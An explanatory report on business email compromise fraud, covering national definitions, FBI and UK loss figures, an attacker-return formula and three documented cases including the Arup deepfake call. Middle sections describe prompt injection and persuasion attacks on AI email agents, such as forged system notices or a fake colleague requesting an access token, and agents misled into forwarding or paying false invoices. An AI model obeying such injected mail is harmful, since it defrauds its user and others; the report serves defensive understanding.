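# AI agents as targets and instruments of business email compromise and social engineering

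## Business email compromise, and agents with access to work accounts

Business email compromise (BEC) is fraud that uses a forged or hijacked business message to obtain a payment or confidential data. Typically, an employee who handles payments gets a message asking for a transfer or giving a new account number for a supplier. The criminals rely mostly on social engineering, which means deceiving someone into acting against their own or their employer's interest. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 24,768 BEC complaints in 2025, with losses of about $3.05 billion, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

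National agencies define business email compromise (BEC) differently. The FBI counts scams in which fraudsters compromise email accounts or other channels, such as phone numbers and virtual meetings, to move money without authority. A British infographic, *Business email compromise* (2024), covers only cases in which the criminal gets into a work email account. *Protecting Against Business Email Compromise and Payment Fraud* (2025), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, requires only that the attacker impersonate a legitimate business contact. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2020) includes scams that obtain goods instead of money. A firm that pays a fake invoice from a lookalike address has therefore suffered BEC under the Irish definition but not under the infographic's, and comparisons of national figures have to allow for such differences.

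### The three usual forms

The simplest form uses a forged or lookalike sender address. Email's original transmission protocol had no way to check that a message came from the address in its "From" line, so a criminal can put someone else's address there. Other criminals register a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) that closely resembles the real one. Some seek goods instead of money. The FBI's 2023 notice *Business Email Compromise Tactics Used to Facilitate the Acquisition of Commodities* describes criminals who posed as American companies, using the names of current or former employees, to obtain goods from vendors. In the Australian version of this scam, the vendor sends the goods to the criminal and invoices the impersonated company.

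In an account takeover, a criminal steals the password or login session for a real account and uses it. This is more dangerous because the criminal writes from the true address and can copy from the owner's past correspondence. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes two common uses: posing as a senior executive to have a false invoice raised, and asking to change the bank account that receives a worker's salary. Criminals also use hijacked accounts to take over others. In *More businesses hit by email account compromises* (2026), New Zealand's cyber agency, the NCSC, reported a spike in takeovers, with financial services hit hardest. It found criminals using the accounts to send mass phishing emails that led to fake login pages.

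The remaining form involves a hijacked or impersonated supplier. The criminal gets into a supplier's mailbox, changes the bank details on legitimate invoices and sends them to customers who owe the money and are expecting a bill. A forged address can also be enough. The Irish NCSC cites a local authority that paid over €500,000 in 2023 on a fake invoice from a spoofed supplier address and never recovered it. Supplier fraud can use either forgery or mailbox hijacking, but it is listed separately because it can work even if the paying firm's own mail security is perfect, since any break-in happened at another company.

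### One invented payment diversion

Payment diversion is the form of BEC in which a genuine or invented payment goes to the criminal's account. The Irish NCSC divides a BEC attack into five stages: research, access or forgery, deception, transfer, and moving the money on.

Hallam & Reed makes furniture and buys its timber from a mill called Norrvik. A criminal learns from public sources who supplies whom and who handles the accounts at each firm. A bookkeeper at Norrvik then enters her password on a fake login page, which gives the criminal access to her mailbox. The criminal reads her mail unnoticed for two weeks and finds that Hallam & Reed will owe €48,000 at the end of the month. When the invoice falls due, the criminal sends it from the bookkeeper's own account, correct except for the bank details, with a note that the mill has changed banks. The clerk at Hallam & Reed knows the bookkeeper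 and was expecting the invoice, so he updates the supplier's record and pays on Friday.

The money lands in a mule account, a bank account whose holder passes on stolen funds, and within hours it moves to a second bank abroad. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) found that banks in the United Kingdom and Hong Kong often served as the intermediary stop. Neither firm notices until Norrvik chases the unpaid bill three weeks later. The Irish NCSC warns that most funds are unrecoverable unless someone raises the alarm within the first few hours. But it also cites a company that recovered all of the €98,000 it had sent to a Portuguese account in 2022, because the bank cancelled the payment.

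A call-back check could have prevented the loss of the €48,000. This check confirms a payment request outside the message thread, using a contact detail already on file. If the clerk had called the number he used last year, the bookkeeper would have told him that the mill had not changed banks. Calling a number printed on the new invoice does not verify the request, because the criminal may have put it there.

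### What sender authentication proves

Mail systems can use DMARC to detect forgery, but it is easy to expect too much of it. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) sets out the current standard for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. DMARC builds on two older checks. With SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending system attaches a digital signature that the receiving server can verify. DMARC ties the results of these checks to the domain in the "From" line. *DMARC is now a formal internet standard for e-mail security*, from the Dutch domain registry SIDN, explains that the domain owner can also advise receiving servers to deliver failed messages anyway, mark them as spam or reject them, but the receiving organisation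 decides what to do.

A pass therefore establishes that the domain in the "From" line authorised the message. This helps against a criminal who forges a firm's exact address, but not against one who uses a lookalike domain, because the criminal owns that domain and can authorise its mail. It also doesn't help with the Norrvik invoice, which came from Norrvik's own mail system. No test of where a message came from can establish whether the mill has changed banks. According to British government advice reproduced in KnowBe4's *NCSC offers advice for thwarting BEC attacks*, ordinary spam filters may struggle too, since criminals send BEC messages in small numbers and sometimes from a genuine account they have broken into.

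### The parts of a mailbox agent

Firms now give some clerical work to AI agents, which are systems that read content and take actions, such as sending mail, on a user's behalf. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) tested 63 email agent applications and describes three parts of an email agent system. A language model interprets the user's request and chooses the next step. A layer of ordinary software, which the paper calls the framework, runs the tools. The mail service stores the messages and carries out the operations.

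The model can access the mailbox only through the agent's framework. Suppose the purchasing manager at Hallam & Reed asks her agent to find this month's timber invoice and send it to accounts. The model produces a request to search the mailbox. The framework passes that request to the mail service and adds the results to the model's input. The model reads them and produces a second request, to send a message, which the framework also carries out.

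Wu and colleagues write the information behind each of the model's choices as C = ⟨P, I, M, Ω⟩, where P is the developer's standing instructions, I is the user's current request, M is the mail the agent has retrieved so far, and Ω is the list of available tools. The model uses these to choose a mailbox operation, or falls back on a refusal or a harmless text reply. In their threat model, the attacker has no password and no access to the user's device, the mail server or the agent's software, but knows an email address and can add to M by sending mail to it.

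An agent's workspace credentials determine which of its decisions it can carry out. These credentials are the permissions and access tokens that let it use a person's or firm's mail, files, calendar and business applications. An access token is a digital key that lets a program use an account without entering the password again. The mail service will carry out any permitted request that comes with a valid token, even if someone has tricked the agent into sending it.

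Four permissions matter most for fraud, and they differ in who can still catch a mistake.

- **Reading** looks harmless, but a deceived agent that can only read can still mislead its user, for instance by reporting in a summary that a supplier's new bank details are in order.
- **Drafting** produces text that goes nowhere until the user approves it. The protection is as good as the user's attention, which is likely to fade after the two-hundredth good draft.
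- **Sending** removes that approval. The message goes out from the user's real address and passes sender authentication like any other. An agent that can both read and send can also pass confidential mail to an outsider.
- **Paying** moves money, and a bank may not be able to reverse the transfer in time.

The Irish NCSC advises firms to keep payment platforms isolated from email systems where possible. An agent with credentials for both removes that isolation. Permissions also limit the damage because, as Wu and colleagues point out, an attacker who controls an agent's choices can perform only the operations its owner has allowed.

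### Two ways to mislead an agent

Prompt injection is text placed in content an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The text may be an open command or a forged notice that seems to come from the mail system. It works because a language model receives its developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one run of text. David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that this makes it different from SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs data as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by enforcing a separation between data and commands. A language model only predicts the next piece of text, so it has no such separation to enforce, and David C suspects that developers may never be able to fully prevent prompt injection.

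A persuasion attack is a plausible but dishonest request to an agent, with no planted command or forged system notice. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tests email agents against such requests, excluding messages that try to override the agent's instructions or imitate system directives. In one sample email, a supposed colleague on a shared technical project asks for an access token. An honest colleague might send much the same message, so a filter that searches for planted commands would find nothing. Because an email agent, unlike a spam filter, may carry out the request it reads, the test measures separately whether the agent spots the fraud and whether it complies.

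Both attacks differ from account takeover, in which the criminal has the password or login session and can use the mailbox directly. A criminal who misleads an agent has neither, and can do only what the agent can be misled into doing.

### Three roles for AI

AI can enter this fraud in three places. In the most familiar, the criminal uses it to create the messages. The FBI notes that chat generators can quickly produce official-sounding emails in the style of a chief executive, and that criminals can use cloned voices to request wire transfers. The recipient still decides whether to comply, but AI changes how much work the attempt takes and how convincing it is.

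An agent is the victim when incoming content deceives it into acting against its user. If Hallam & Reed's agent had permission to pay invoices, it could have paid the false one without any person being deceived. An agent is the vector when a criminal uses it to deceive other people in its user's name. Wu and colleagues list phishing mail sent from the user's own mailbox among the results of a successful attack. This gives a criminal much of the value of a hijacked mailbox without the need to steal a password. An agent can also be a vector without being a victim. A criminal who has already taken over the manager's account could give her agent orders, which it would obey because they appear to come from her.

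Official statistics do not yet separate scams that target AI agents from scams that use AI as an instrument. The FBI applies its "AI related" label to any complaint that refers to AI, so a complaint about a cloned voice and one about a deceived agent would get the same label.

One agent can play two roles in the same fraud, and the division still holds if the roles describe deceptions rather than agents. Suppose the purchasing manager's agent may read and send email but not make payments. It receives a false invoice from outside, takes it for genuine, and forwards it to the accounts clerk, adding that the manager wants it paid this week. The clerk pays. The agent is the victim when the criminal deceives it and the vector when the clerk is deceived, and the fraud needed both deceptions to succeed.

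Counting the agent's errors and the clerk's separately helps show whether the agent raises or lowers the firm's risk. To use made-up figures, if the agent forwards one false invoice in five and the clerk pays one in four of those, the criminal collects on one attempt in twenty. If the same clerk would have paid only one in fifty invoices that came straight from a stranger, the agent has more than doubled the criminal's chances. If the clerk would have paid one in ten, the agent has halved them. The result depends on how much credibility the agent adds to the invoice. A bare forward, plainly marked as unchecked outside mail, adds very little, but the clerk in the example acted on the manager's apparent approval.

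David C calls this kind of failure a "confused deputy", in which a component with high privileges makes a request on behalf of someone with low ones. In this case the privilege is the manager's standing with her colleagues. He recommends that while a model is processing information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule came out of an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger cannot send mail as the purchasing manager, so an agent handling a stranger's email could not do so either, though it might leave her a draft. The rule would have stopped the forwarded invoice. It would also remove much of the convenience the manager wanted from an agent, because dealing with outside mail is a large part of the job. It gives less protection when the false invoice comes from Norrvik's real mailbox, because Norrvik is entitled to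 send invoices.

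## How much the fraud takes, and how an attacker's return is calculated

BEC accounted for about 15% of the $20.9 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2025. Only investment fraud took more, at $8.6 billion. The mean loss per BEC complaint was about $123,000, roughly six times the mean for internet crime as a whole. (Dividing the 2025 losses by 21,442, the complaint count for 2024, would wrongly raise it to $142,000.)

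A criminal's earnings also depend on how many attempts fail, how much of the money banks recover and what the attempts cost. Loss statistics help estimate some of these factors but are of little use for others.

### Six years of reported losses

The yearly figures below come from the FBI's *2022 Internet Crime Report*, its *2024 IC3 Annual Report* and the 2025 edition. The figures in the last two columns come from dividing the FBI's totals.

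| Year | BEC complaints | BEC losses | Mean per complaint | Share of all reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 19,369 | $1.87 billion | $96,000 | 44% |
| 2021 | 19,954 | $2.40 billion | $120,000 | 35% |
| 2022 | 21,832 | $2.74 billion | $126,000 | 27% |
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 | 24% |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 | 17% |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 | 15% |

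Reported BEC losses have grown more slowly since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. They rose by 47% between 2020 and 2022 and by 11% between 2022 and 2025, and some of that 11% is inflation. From 2023, almost any criminal could get fluent business English on demand, and if that had set off a boom in BEC, losses should have climbed faster.

The best evidence of an acceleration is the 16% rise in BEC complaints in 2025, after they had stayed flat since 2022. But complaints to the FBI about all internet crime rose by 17% that year, so people may only be reporting more. The mean BEC loss fell for the second year in a row.

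The table is good evidence that language models have not yet produced a large net rise in reported BEC losses, but it doesn't show that AI made no difference. Criminals may have sent more messages, or better ones, while banks and accounts departments got better at stopping the payments, which would keep losses level. Some criminals may also have moved to investment fraud, where reported losses rose from $336 million in 2020 to $8.6 billion in 2025.

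### The share that victims attribute to AI

The FBI published its first AI figures in its 2025 report. It labelled 22,364 complaints as AI-related, with losses of $893 million, including $632 million from investment fraud. BEC accounted for 135 of these complaints and just over $30 million of the losses. That is about half a percent of all BEC complaints and 1% of all BEC losses. A few more BEC complaints may carry the label, because the FBI's breakdown by crime type covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364.

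These numbers attribute a negligible share of BEC to AI, which is probably an undercount, because a complaint gets the AI label only if it mentions AI, and BEC victims seldom have a reason to mention it. The clerk at Hallam & Reed would have read the same invoice and note whether a person or a chatbot wrote them, so he could not have told the police which it was. Victims of a cloned voice, however, have good reason to suspect AI once they learn that the real chief executive never called.

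The labelled cases therefore probably lean towards voice and video. That could explain their high mean loss of $224,000, but so could a few very large thefts among the 135 complaints.

The FBI argues that the gap between AI-related investment losses of $632 million and a total of more than $8 billion demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the gap would look the same if most investment fraudsters used no AI. SecureWorld (2026), a security news site, calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is probably right, although some victims may blame AI for a message that a person wrote. The 1% measures how often BEC victims noticed or suspected AI, so it is a poor guide to how often criminals used it.

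### Silent victims, failed attempts and very large thefts

Nobody knows how many victims don't report the fraud. CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) makes this point about internet crime in general, and firms have an extra reason not to report if they fear what customers will think. Unreported cases make the FBI's total too low. Their effect on the mean loss is harder to guess, because it depends on whether small losses go unreported more often than large ones.

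The FBI's data also omit most failed attempts, because a clerk who deletes a fake invoice rarely files a complaint. Some failures are included, since people can complain without having lost anything. In 2024 only 256,256 of the 859,532 complaints reported an actual loss, and many of the others were probably about phishing and extortion messages that the recipient ignored. If some BEC complaints also involved no loss, the mean loss for firms that did pay is higher than the table suggests.

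The number of attempts can change a lot without much effect on the number of thefts. In a foreword to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, BioCatch reported that scam attempts at nine British financial institutions rose by 62% in 2025. Confirmed cases of customers tricked into making payments rose by 7% across the industry. The comparison is rough, because BioCatch sells fraud-detection software and its figure also covers scams against private individuals. It still shows why a slow rise in losses is weak evidence about what criminals are doing.

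The FBI's tables contain only counts and totals, so they give a mean loss but not the median, which would better represent an ordinary theft. The 73 BEC complainants under the age of 20 reported an average loss of $207,000, while the 1,250 complainants in their twenties reported an average of $37,000. People under 20 don't usually handle larger invoices than their older colleagues, so a handful of huge losses almost certainly raised the younger group's average. Large losses also raise the average for all complainants, though less visibly, since one theft of $6 million adds as much to the total as 49 average ones.

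The mean is still the right figure for a criminal who makes thousands of attempts, because the rare large payments are part of the income, but the median is a better forecast for one who makes ten.

### British banks and an American insurer

UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, counts cases in which someone tricks an account holder into sending money. Business and other non-personal accounts lost £73.3 million this way in 2020, £84.9 million in 2024 and £75.6 million in 2025. About £29 million of the 2025 figure came from purchase and investment scams, which are not BEC. The two categories closest to BEC are invoice scams and "CEO fraud", in which the criminal poses as a senior executive. Losses from each fell in 2025 to their lowest since the series began in 2020.

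Both belong to a wider group of scams that redirect a payment to the wrong person, which also includes impersonation of police or bank staff. According to Payment Expert (2026), the group's share of losses fell from more than half in 2020 to under a quarter in 2025. UK Finance, a banking trade body, credits the banks' investment in prevention and better customer awareness. It would be expected to favour that explanation, but its figures also show no sign of an AI-driven surge in invoice fraud.

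UK Finance also publishes victims' accounts of where a scam began. Scams that started by email made up 12% of losses in 2022 and 7% in 2025. But the share with no known starting point rose from 4% to 24% over the same period, so unidentified email fraud may explain some of the apparent fall.

The British cases are far smaller than the American ones. The mean loss for a business account in 2025 was about £10,000, or £19,000 without purchase scams, which make up more than half of the cases. The difference is probably partly because British banks record small losses that an American firm would never report to the FBI. An estimate of what criminals earn could therefore vary severalfold depending on which country's average it uses.

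Insurance claims come closer to the American figure. Coalition, a cyber insurer with more than 100,000 policyholders, separates BEC claims from claims for funds transfer fraud, in which money is sent to a criminal. In Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), 52% of the funds transfer claims began as BEC, with an average loss of $112,000. The average can vary a lot from year to year. Insurance Journal (2025) reported an average initial loss of $185,000 for BEC claims that included a fraudulent transfer in 2024.

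Coalition's customers made BEC claims at a rate of 0.47% in 2025, or about one policyholder in 210, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture*. The average BEC claim was only $27,000. Many of these incidents involve no stolen payment. Insurance Journal reported that nearly 30% included a fraudulent transfer in 2024. That share is the closest figure in the loss data to a success rate, but it excludes all the messages that failed, because it covers only incidents serious enough for a claim.

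### How much of the money comes back

When a victim reports a fraudulent transfer quickly enough, the FBI's Recovery Asset Team can send the details to the receiving bank and ask it to freeze the account. In 2025 the team did this in 3,900 incidents, and banks froze $679 million (58%) of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to take. The success rate was 61% for transfers within the United States, according to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*. Subtracting those cases from the total gives a success rate of about 52% for transfers abroad.

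The overall rate was 73% in 2022 and 66% in 2024, but this is weaker evidence of a decline than it looks. The 2022 figure covers only BEC payments between American accounts. The team began handling international transfers in April 2024, and in 2025 it handled more tech-support scams and account takeovers, which can spread money across 50 or more transactions at once.

These percentages apply only to thefts that reached the team in time and met its criteria. In 2022, banks froze $433 million in BEC money, about 16% of all BEC losses reported that year. In 2025, the share was at most about 22%, which assumes that every frozen dollar came from BEC. Banks also recover some money without the FBI's help, so the true share is uncertain, but criminals appear to keep most of what victims send them. Similarly, about a quarter of Coalition's funds transfer claims in 2024 ended in at least a partial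 recovery.

Recovering stolen money depends on whether the victim acts before the criminal moves it, and no fixed deadline can guarantee success. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) describes the first 48 hours as often decisive. The FBI cites home buyers who noticed a fraud two days after sending $956,342 and got nearly all of it back. In a $6.7 million theft it also cites, banks froze $5.1 million, but the rest went to Spain and China as soon as it arrived. None of these figures shows the share recovered after one hour, one day or one week, so a firm can't use them to work out the value of a faster alarm.

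Business victims in Britain got back £34.6 million in 2025, or 46% of their losses, but this includes refunds from their own banks, which don't reduce what the criminal keeps. Only money that a bank stops or retrieves does that.

### The return formula

These quantities fit into a short formula for the attacker's return, meaning expected takings after recovered money and laundering costs, less the cost of the attempts:

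return = n(pAk − c) − F

Each attempt has a chance p of producing a payment of average size A, so it brings in pA on average. The criminal keeps a share k of that and spends c on the attempt, which leaves kpA − c. The return is that amount multiplied by the number of attempts, minus the fixed cost.

| Symbol | Meaning | What the loss data supply |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of attempts | Nothing usable |
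| p | Chance that an attempt leads to a payment | Nothing usable |
| A | Average amount of a successful theft | About $112,000 to $123,000 in the FBI and Coalition data for 2025, far less in Britain |
| k | Share kept after recovery and laundering | A rough figure for recovery, nothing on laundering fees |
| c | Cost of one attempt | Nothing |
| F | Fixed cost, such as software, whatever the number of attempts | Nothing |

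The FBI's data give an estimate of the number of successful thefts, which is the number of attempts (n) multiplied by the success rate (p). If every BEC complaint in 2025 had involved one payment, the 24,768 thefts could have come from a million attempts with a success rate of 2.5%, or from 100 million with a rate of 0.025%. The FBI's table would be identical in both cases, so estimating n and p separately takes experiments that also count failed attempts.

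The freezes suggest a starting value of about 0.8 for k, before the criminal pays anyone to launder the money. Multiplying that by the average theft probably overstates the takings a little, because banks seem to be better at recovering money from large thefts. Coalition's recoveries in 2025 averaged $202,000, according to Risk & Insurance, well above its average loss from BEC-related transfers. The formula also omits the risk of prison, so a positive return doesn't mean that a cautious person would attempt the fraud.

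Suppose, as a made-up example, that a successful theft leaves the criminal with $60,000 and each attempt costs $50. If one attempt in a hundred works, the average attempt brings in $600, a profit of $550 before fixed costs. Cutting the cost per attempt to $5 raises that profit by only 8%, while doubling the success rate more than doubles it.

If only one attempt in a thousand works, the average attempt brings in $60 and the profit is $10. The same cut in cost, from $50 to $5 an attempt, raises the profit to $55. At one success in two thousand, the criminal loses $20 an attempt at the old cost and makes $25 at the new one. Cheaper messages therefore matter most to criminals whose attempts nearly always fail, and they can make many attempts worthwhile that weren't before. A criminal who already succeeds fairly often gains much more from a message or an agent that is more likely to get the payment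 made than from a cheaper one.

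## What fraudsters had to do in three documented cases

Loss totals are a poor measure of the work behind a theft, and AI can make fraud cheaper to commit only if it saves some of that work. Three large frauds have unusually full public records. Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, took more than $120 million from Google and Facebook between 2013 and 2015. In 2020, criminals diverted a $10 million loan from Norfund, the Norwegian state's investment fund for developing countries. In 2024, an employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent about $25.6 million to criminals who had imitated his managers on a video call.

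The losses in all three cases were unusually large. Even the smallest, Norfund's, was about 80 times the mean BEC loss reported to the FBI in 2025, and criminals presumably put more work into a $10 million fraud than a $100,000 one.

### False invoices to Google and Facebook

Rimasauskas registered a company in Latvia with the same name as an Asian hardware manufacturer and opened bank accounts for it in Latvia and Cyprus, according to *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. CyberScoop names the manufacturer as Quanta, which built servers and other components for Facebook and Google. Staff at the two companies, which regularly did multimillion-dollar business with Quanta, then received emails, seemingly from Quanta employees, with instructions to send money they owed for real goods to the new accounts. Facebook paid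 $99 million and Google paid $23 million.

To do this, Rimasauskas had to know that both companies bought from Quanta. Prosecutors haven't explained how he found out, and their account doesn't mention a break-in at either company or identify the check that failed. Judging from the outcome, presumably nobody called Quanta back to check. It is harder to explain why the payments went on for about two years, since the real Quanta was missing money its customers owed it.

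Rimasauskas also had to deceive the banks, which might have asked why a Latvian company was receiving such sums. He arranged for them to receive forged invoices, contracts and letters that carried false corporate stamps and appeared to be signed by the victims' executives. He then quickly moved the money through accounts in Latvia, Cyprus, Slovakia, Lithuania, Hungary and Hong Kong.

Lithuanian police arrested Rimasauskas in March 2017. In 2019, an American judge sentenced him to five years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $49.7 million and pay $26.5 million in restitution. Google and Facebook said they had recovered most of the money, according to Computing's *US court jails scammer who fleeced Facebook and Google out of $120m*. If the restitution equals what the companies never got back, they recovered nearly 80%, but prosecutors don't say how the court calculated the restitution.

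### Norfund's diverted loan

The Norfund case has the best timeline, because Norway's Auditor General, Riksrevisjonen, investigated it. On 27 September 2019, criminals got into the email account of an employee at Norfund's Bangkok office, probably through phishing. They set the account to forward its mail and spent months learning how Norfund made payments. By early March 2020 they knew Norfund was about to send 100 million kroner (about $10 million) to LOLC, a Cambodian microfinance institution.

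The criminals created fake email accounts for staff at both organisations and used them to take over the conversation. On 10 March, posing as LOLC, they sent Norfund the details of an account in Mexico. Norfund paid on 16 March, 171 days after the break-in. To avoid suspicion, the criminals then told LOLC that Covid-19 had delayed the loan and told Norfund that the money had arrived. Norfund (2020) described the false correspondence as realistic in structure, content and language, and said that the Mexican account was in the borrower's name.

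Norfund had several chances to stop the fraud. In August 2018 it decided to require a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone, as part of a package of security measures estimated to take 60 hours of work. But it did not introduce the new login step until 7 April 2020, three weeks after the money had gone. Microsoft, which ran the mail service, also issued three warnings about the hijacked account. With the third, on 3 January 2020, it locked the account, but someone soon reopened it, and there is no record of who did. The consultancy PwC, which reviewed the case for Norfund's board, thought the delayed measures would have made the break-in harder, but did not rule out that the fraud would have succeeded anyway.

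Norfund's staff followed the payment procedure, which was the last chance to stop the fraud. Norfund often paid through banks in third countries, so a foreign account did not make staff suspicious, although Norfund later said that paying a Cambodian recipient through Mexico was unusual. It had designed its controls mainly to catch dishonest insiders.

Norfund discovered the fraud on 30 April, when LOLC told it that the Mexican account wasn't LOLC's. That was 45 days after the payment, far beyond the 48 hours that Coalition describes as often decisive for recovery. At about the same time, the criminals tried to divert a payment for another Cambodian recipient to the same Mexican bank. An employee questioned the change, and the real recipient confirmed that the account wasn't theirs.

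Riksrevisjonen reported that none of the money had been recovered by autumn 2020. The police had not identified the criminals, and both the police and Norfund had begun proceedings against the Mexican bank. Norfund's *Annual report 2020* (2022) puts the fraud at $10 million and mentions no recovery in its account of the case.

### The video call at Arup

In mid-January 2024, an Arup finance employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, the South China Morning Post reported. The employee was suspicious at first, according to Fortune (2024), but put his doubts aside after a video call with deepfakes (AI-generated imitations) of the finance chief and other colleagues. Police said everyone else on the call was an impersonation and the criminals had worked from video and audio on YouTube, according to Hong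 Kong Free Press (2024).

The call was less sophisticated than that suggests. According to *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong security secretary's written reply to a legislator in June 2024, the criminals had recorded it in advance and never interacted with the employee during the meeting. They ended it on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message. The Standard, citing a police briefing, reported that they also used email and one-to-one video calls, and told other employees to attend the meeting.

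Within a week the employee had made 15 transfers, totalling HK$200 million, to five local bank accounts. The police received a report on 29 January, about two weeks after the first message. It is not public how long the criminals had prepared or how they chose the employee.

Arup's annual report, *Creating Sustainable Futures*, says the criminals used "fake voice, signatures and images", so they apparently forged documents as well as faces. Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, said in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025) that the criminals had not compromised any of the firm's systems. After the fraud, he spent about 45 minutes making a live deepfake of himself with open-source software. The deepfake wasn't very convincing, but it gives some idea of how little the basic tools cost.

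Arup hasn't said which check failed. Probably nobody called the real finance chief to confirm the transfers during the week they were made. The Hong Kong police advise people to ask a caller to turn their head, or to test them with questions. Either test would probably have exposed the fake meeting, because a recording can't respond.

Arup (2024) put the cost of the fraud, including associated expenses, at £25.4 million. The stolen HK$200 million was worth about £20 million at the time, so the company seems to have recorded the whole theft as a loss, which suggests it had recovered little by then. Arup described the incident as resolved in its later accounts, according to Building's *Accounts show firm has shelled out more than £43m on cost-cutting*. The law firm Saunders noted that almost two years after the fraud, police had announced no arrests.

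### Five stages, with and without an agent

The fraudsters' work in all three cases falls into five stages, similar to the Irish NCSC's but with the victim's approval as a separate stage.

| Stage | Google and Facebook | Norfund | Arup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | No break-in reported | One employee's mailbox, probably by phishing | No systems compromised |
| Learning the business | Knew who supplied both companies; source not public | About five months of watching email | Knew whom to imitate and approach; took faces and voices from public video |
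| False request | Emails in a real supplier's name about real debts | Fake accounts for both sides of a real loan | A message, a recorded video call, then chat messages |
| Approval | Staff paid over about two years | Staff followed the payment procedure | One employee overcame his doubts and made 15 transfers |
| Moving the money | Company with the supplier's name, forged papers for banks, accounts in six jurisdictions | Account in the borrower's name in Mexico | Five local accounts |

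None of the public accounts mentions an AI agent at the victim organisations, so any claim about what an agent with the employee's permissions would have changed is an inference. The facts support some of these inferences better than others.

An agent would probably have changed little at the access stage. No break-in was reported at Google, Facebook or Arup. At Norfund, Microsoft's three warnings went to the organisation and later also to its support desk, so an agent working for the employee in Bangkok might never have seen them. An agent at the support desk could have passed all three to the outside IT supplier, which received only the last. But a written procedure for handling warnings, which Norfund lacked, could have done the same.

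At Norfund, the criminals followed an employee's mail for five months to work out how the fund made payments. An agent that could search and summarise the mailbox could have done most of that reading in far less time. The theft might not have happened much sooner, however, because the criminals probably spent some of those months waiting for a payment worth stealing, and an agent couldn't have made the loan fall due earlier. In the other two cases, the criminals got what they needed without any known access to the victims' mail, so there is no sign that an agent's permissions would have helped them.

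The saving would also have been small compared with the amount stolen. At a hypothetical wage of $5,000 a month, paying someone to watch the Bangkok mailbox from the break-in to the payment would have cost about $28,000, or less than 0.3% of the $10 million. A cheaper way to read email matters more for mailboxes that criminals watch for months without finding anything to steal, but no public record shows how many there were.

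An agent could have written the emails making the false request in the Norfund case, but people wrote them in 2020 without any known help from AI, in language good enough to deceive both sides. AI contributed more at Arup, where the criminals had to imitate several people whom the employee might recognise. Even there, the AI was software for faking video and voices, and it did not need access to anyone's work account.

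A defender's agent might have caught some of these requests. In the two email frauds, it could have compared the sender's address with earlier correspondence, although ordinary software can do that too. At Arup, an agent with access to calendars might have found that the real finance chief had no such meeting scheduled. These inferences are weaker because they assume that someone had set up the agent to make these checks.

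An agent could have made the most difference, for better or worse, at the approval stage. At Norfund, an agent told to follow the payment procedure would probably have sent the money, since the people who followed it did. An agent told to query every change of bank details might have stopped the first theft, just as an employee's question stopped the second, but only a call-back check would have reached the real LOLC.

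The Arup employee doubted the first message until the video call convinced him. An agent that handled only his mail would not have seen the call. If the firm had allowed it to hold suspicious payments, it might have acted on the doubts that he set aside. If it had been authorized to make payments and the message alone had convinced it, it could have lost the money without any video call. The case doesn't show which outcome is more likely.

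An agent with the employee's permissions would not have affected how the criminals moved the money after the payment, unless it had prevented the payment. The criminals moved the money through accounts they controlled, and for Rimasauskas this work included setting up a company and forging papers for banks. Other kinds of AI may help criminals with this step. Saunders reports that Hong Kong police arrested eight people in April 2025 over deepfake schemes that used lost identity cards to open bank accounts.

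### How criminals saved work before AI

Criminals could easily produce convincing documents well before chatbots. In 2018, someone posing as Norfund emailed Alios, a borrower in Tanzania and Zambia, to say that the fund had a new account for loan repayments. Riksrevisjonen found that the criminals had attached a copy of a real Norfund invoice with the account number changed. This meant they didn't need to design an invoice or imitate Norfund's style. Alios paid $800,000, and the fraud came to light only when Norfund followed up on the missing instalment. Riksrevisjonen doesn't connect these criminals with the 2020 theft.

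Fraudsters can use stolen correspondence as a template in the same way. Terje Fjeldvær, head of fraud prevention at Norfund's bank, DNB, said in Norfund's announcement that the payments such criminals request are hard to detect because they look much like the victim's usual ones.

Criminals also reused what they had set up. Rimasauskas used one false supplier against two companies, which spread the fixed cost of registering it and opening its accounts over more than $120 million in payments. The criminals in the Norfund case used the same Mexican bank for their first and second attempts.

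A similar fraud to Arup's also took place on 20 May 2024, when someone posing as a British finance chief contacted an employee of another multinational in Hong Kong, held a video call of nearly 30 minutes and obtained almost HK$4 million. The police believe that this call, too, used altered public video, but they haven't said whether the same people were responsible. The loss was about a fiftieth of Arup's. This was only the third deepfake fraud case that the Hong Kong police had received since they began counting in 2023, so the technique had not yet become common there.

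These cases can't show how many criminals copied documents, but they do affect how to measure the work AI saves criminals. A chatbot that writes invoices saves almost no work if a criminal can falsify a real invoice by changing the account number. It saves more when there is no genuine document to copy, such as when a criminal writes to a stranger whose mail nobody has stolen.

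## What AI-written messages cost and how often people fall for them

A criminal writing to a stranger has no stolen invoice to copy and has to guess what that person would believe. Researchers have used spear phishing, meaning deceptive messages written for a particular recipient, to test how well AI does this. They usually count how many people click a link, since they can't ethically take anyone's money.

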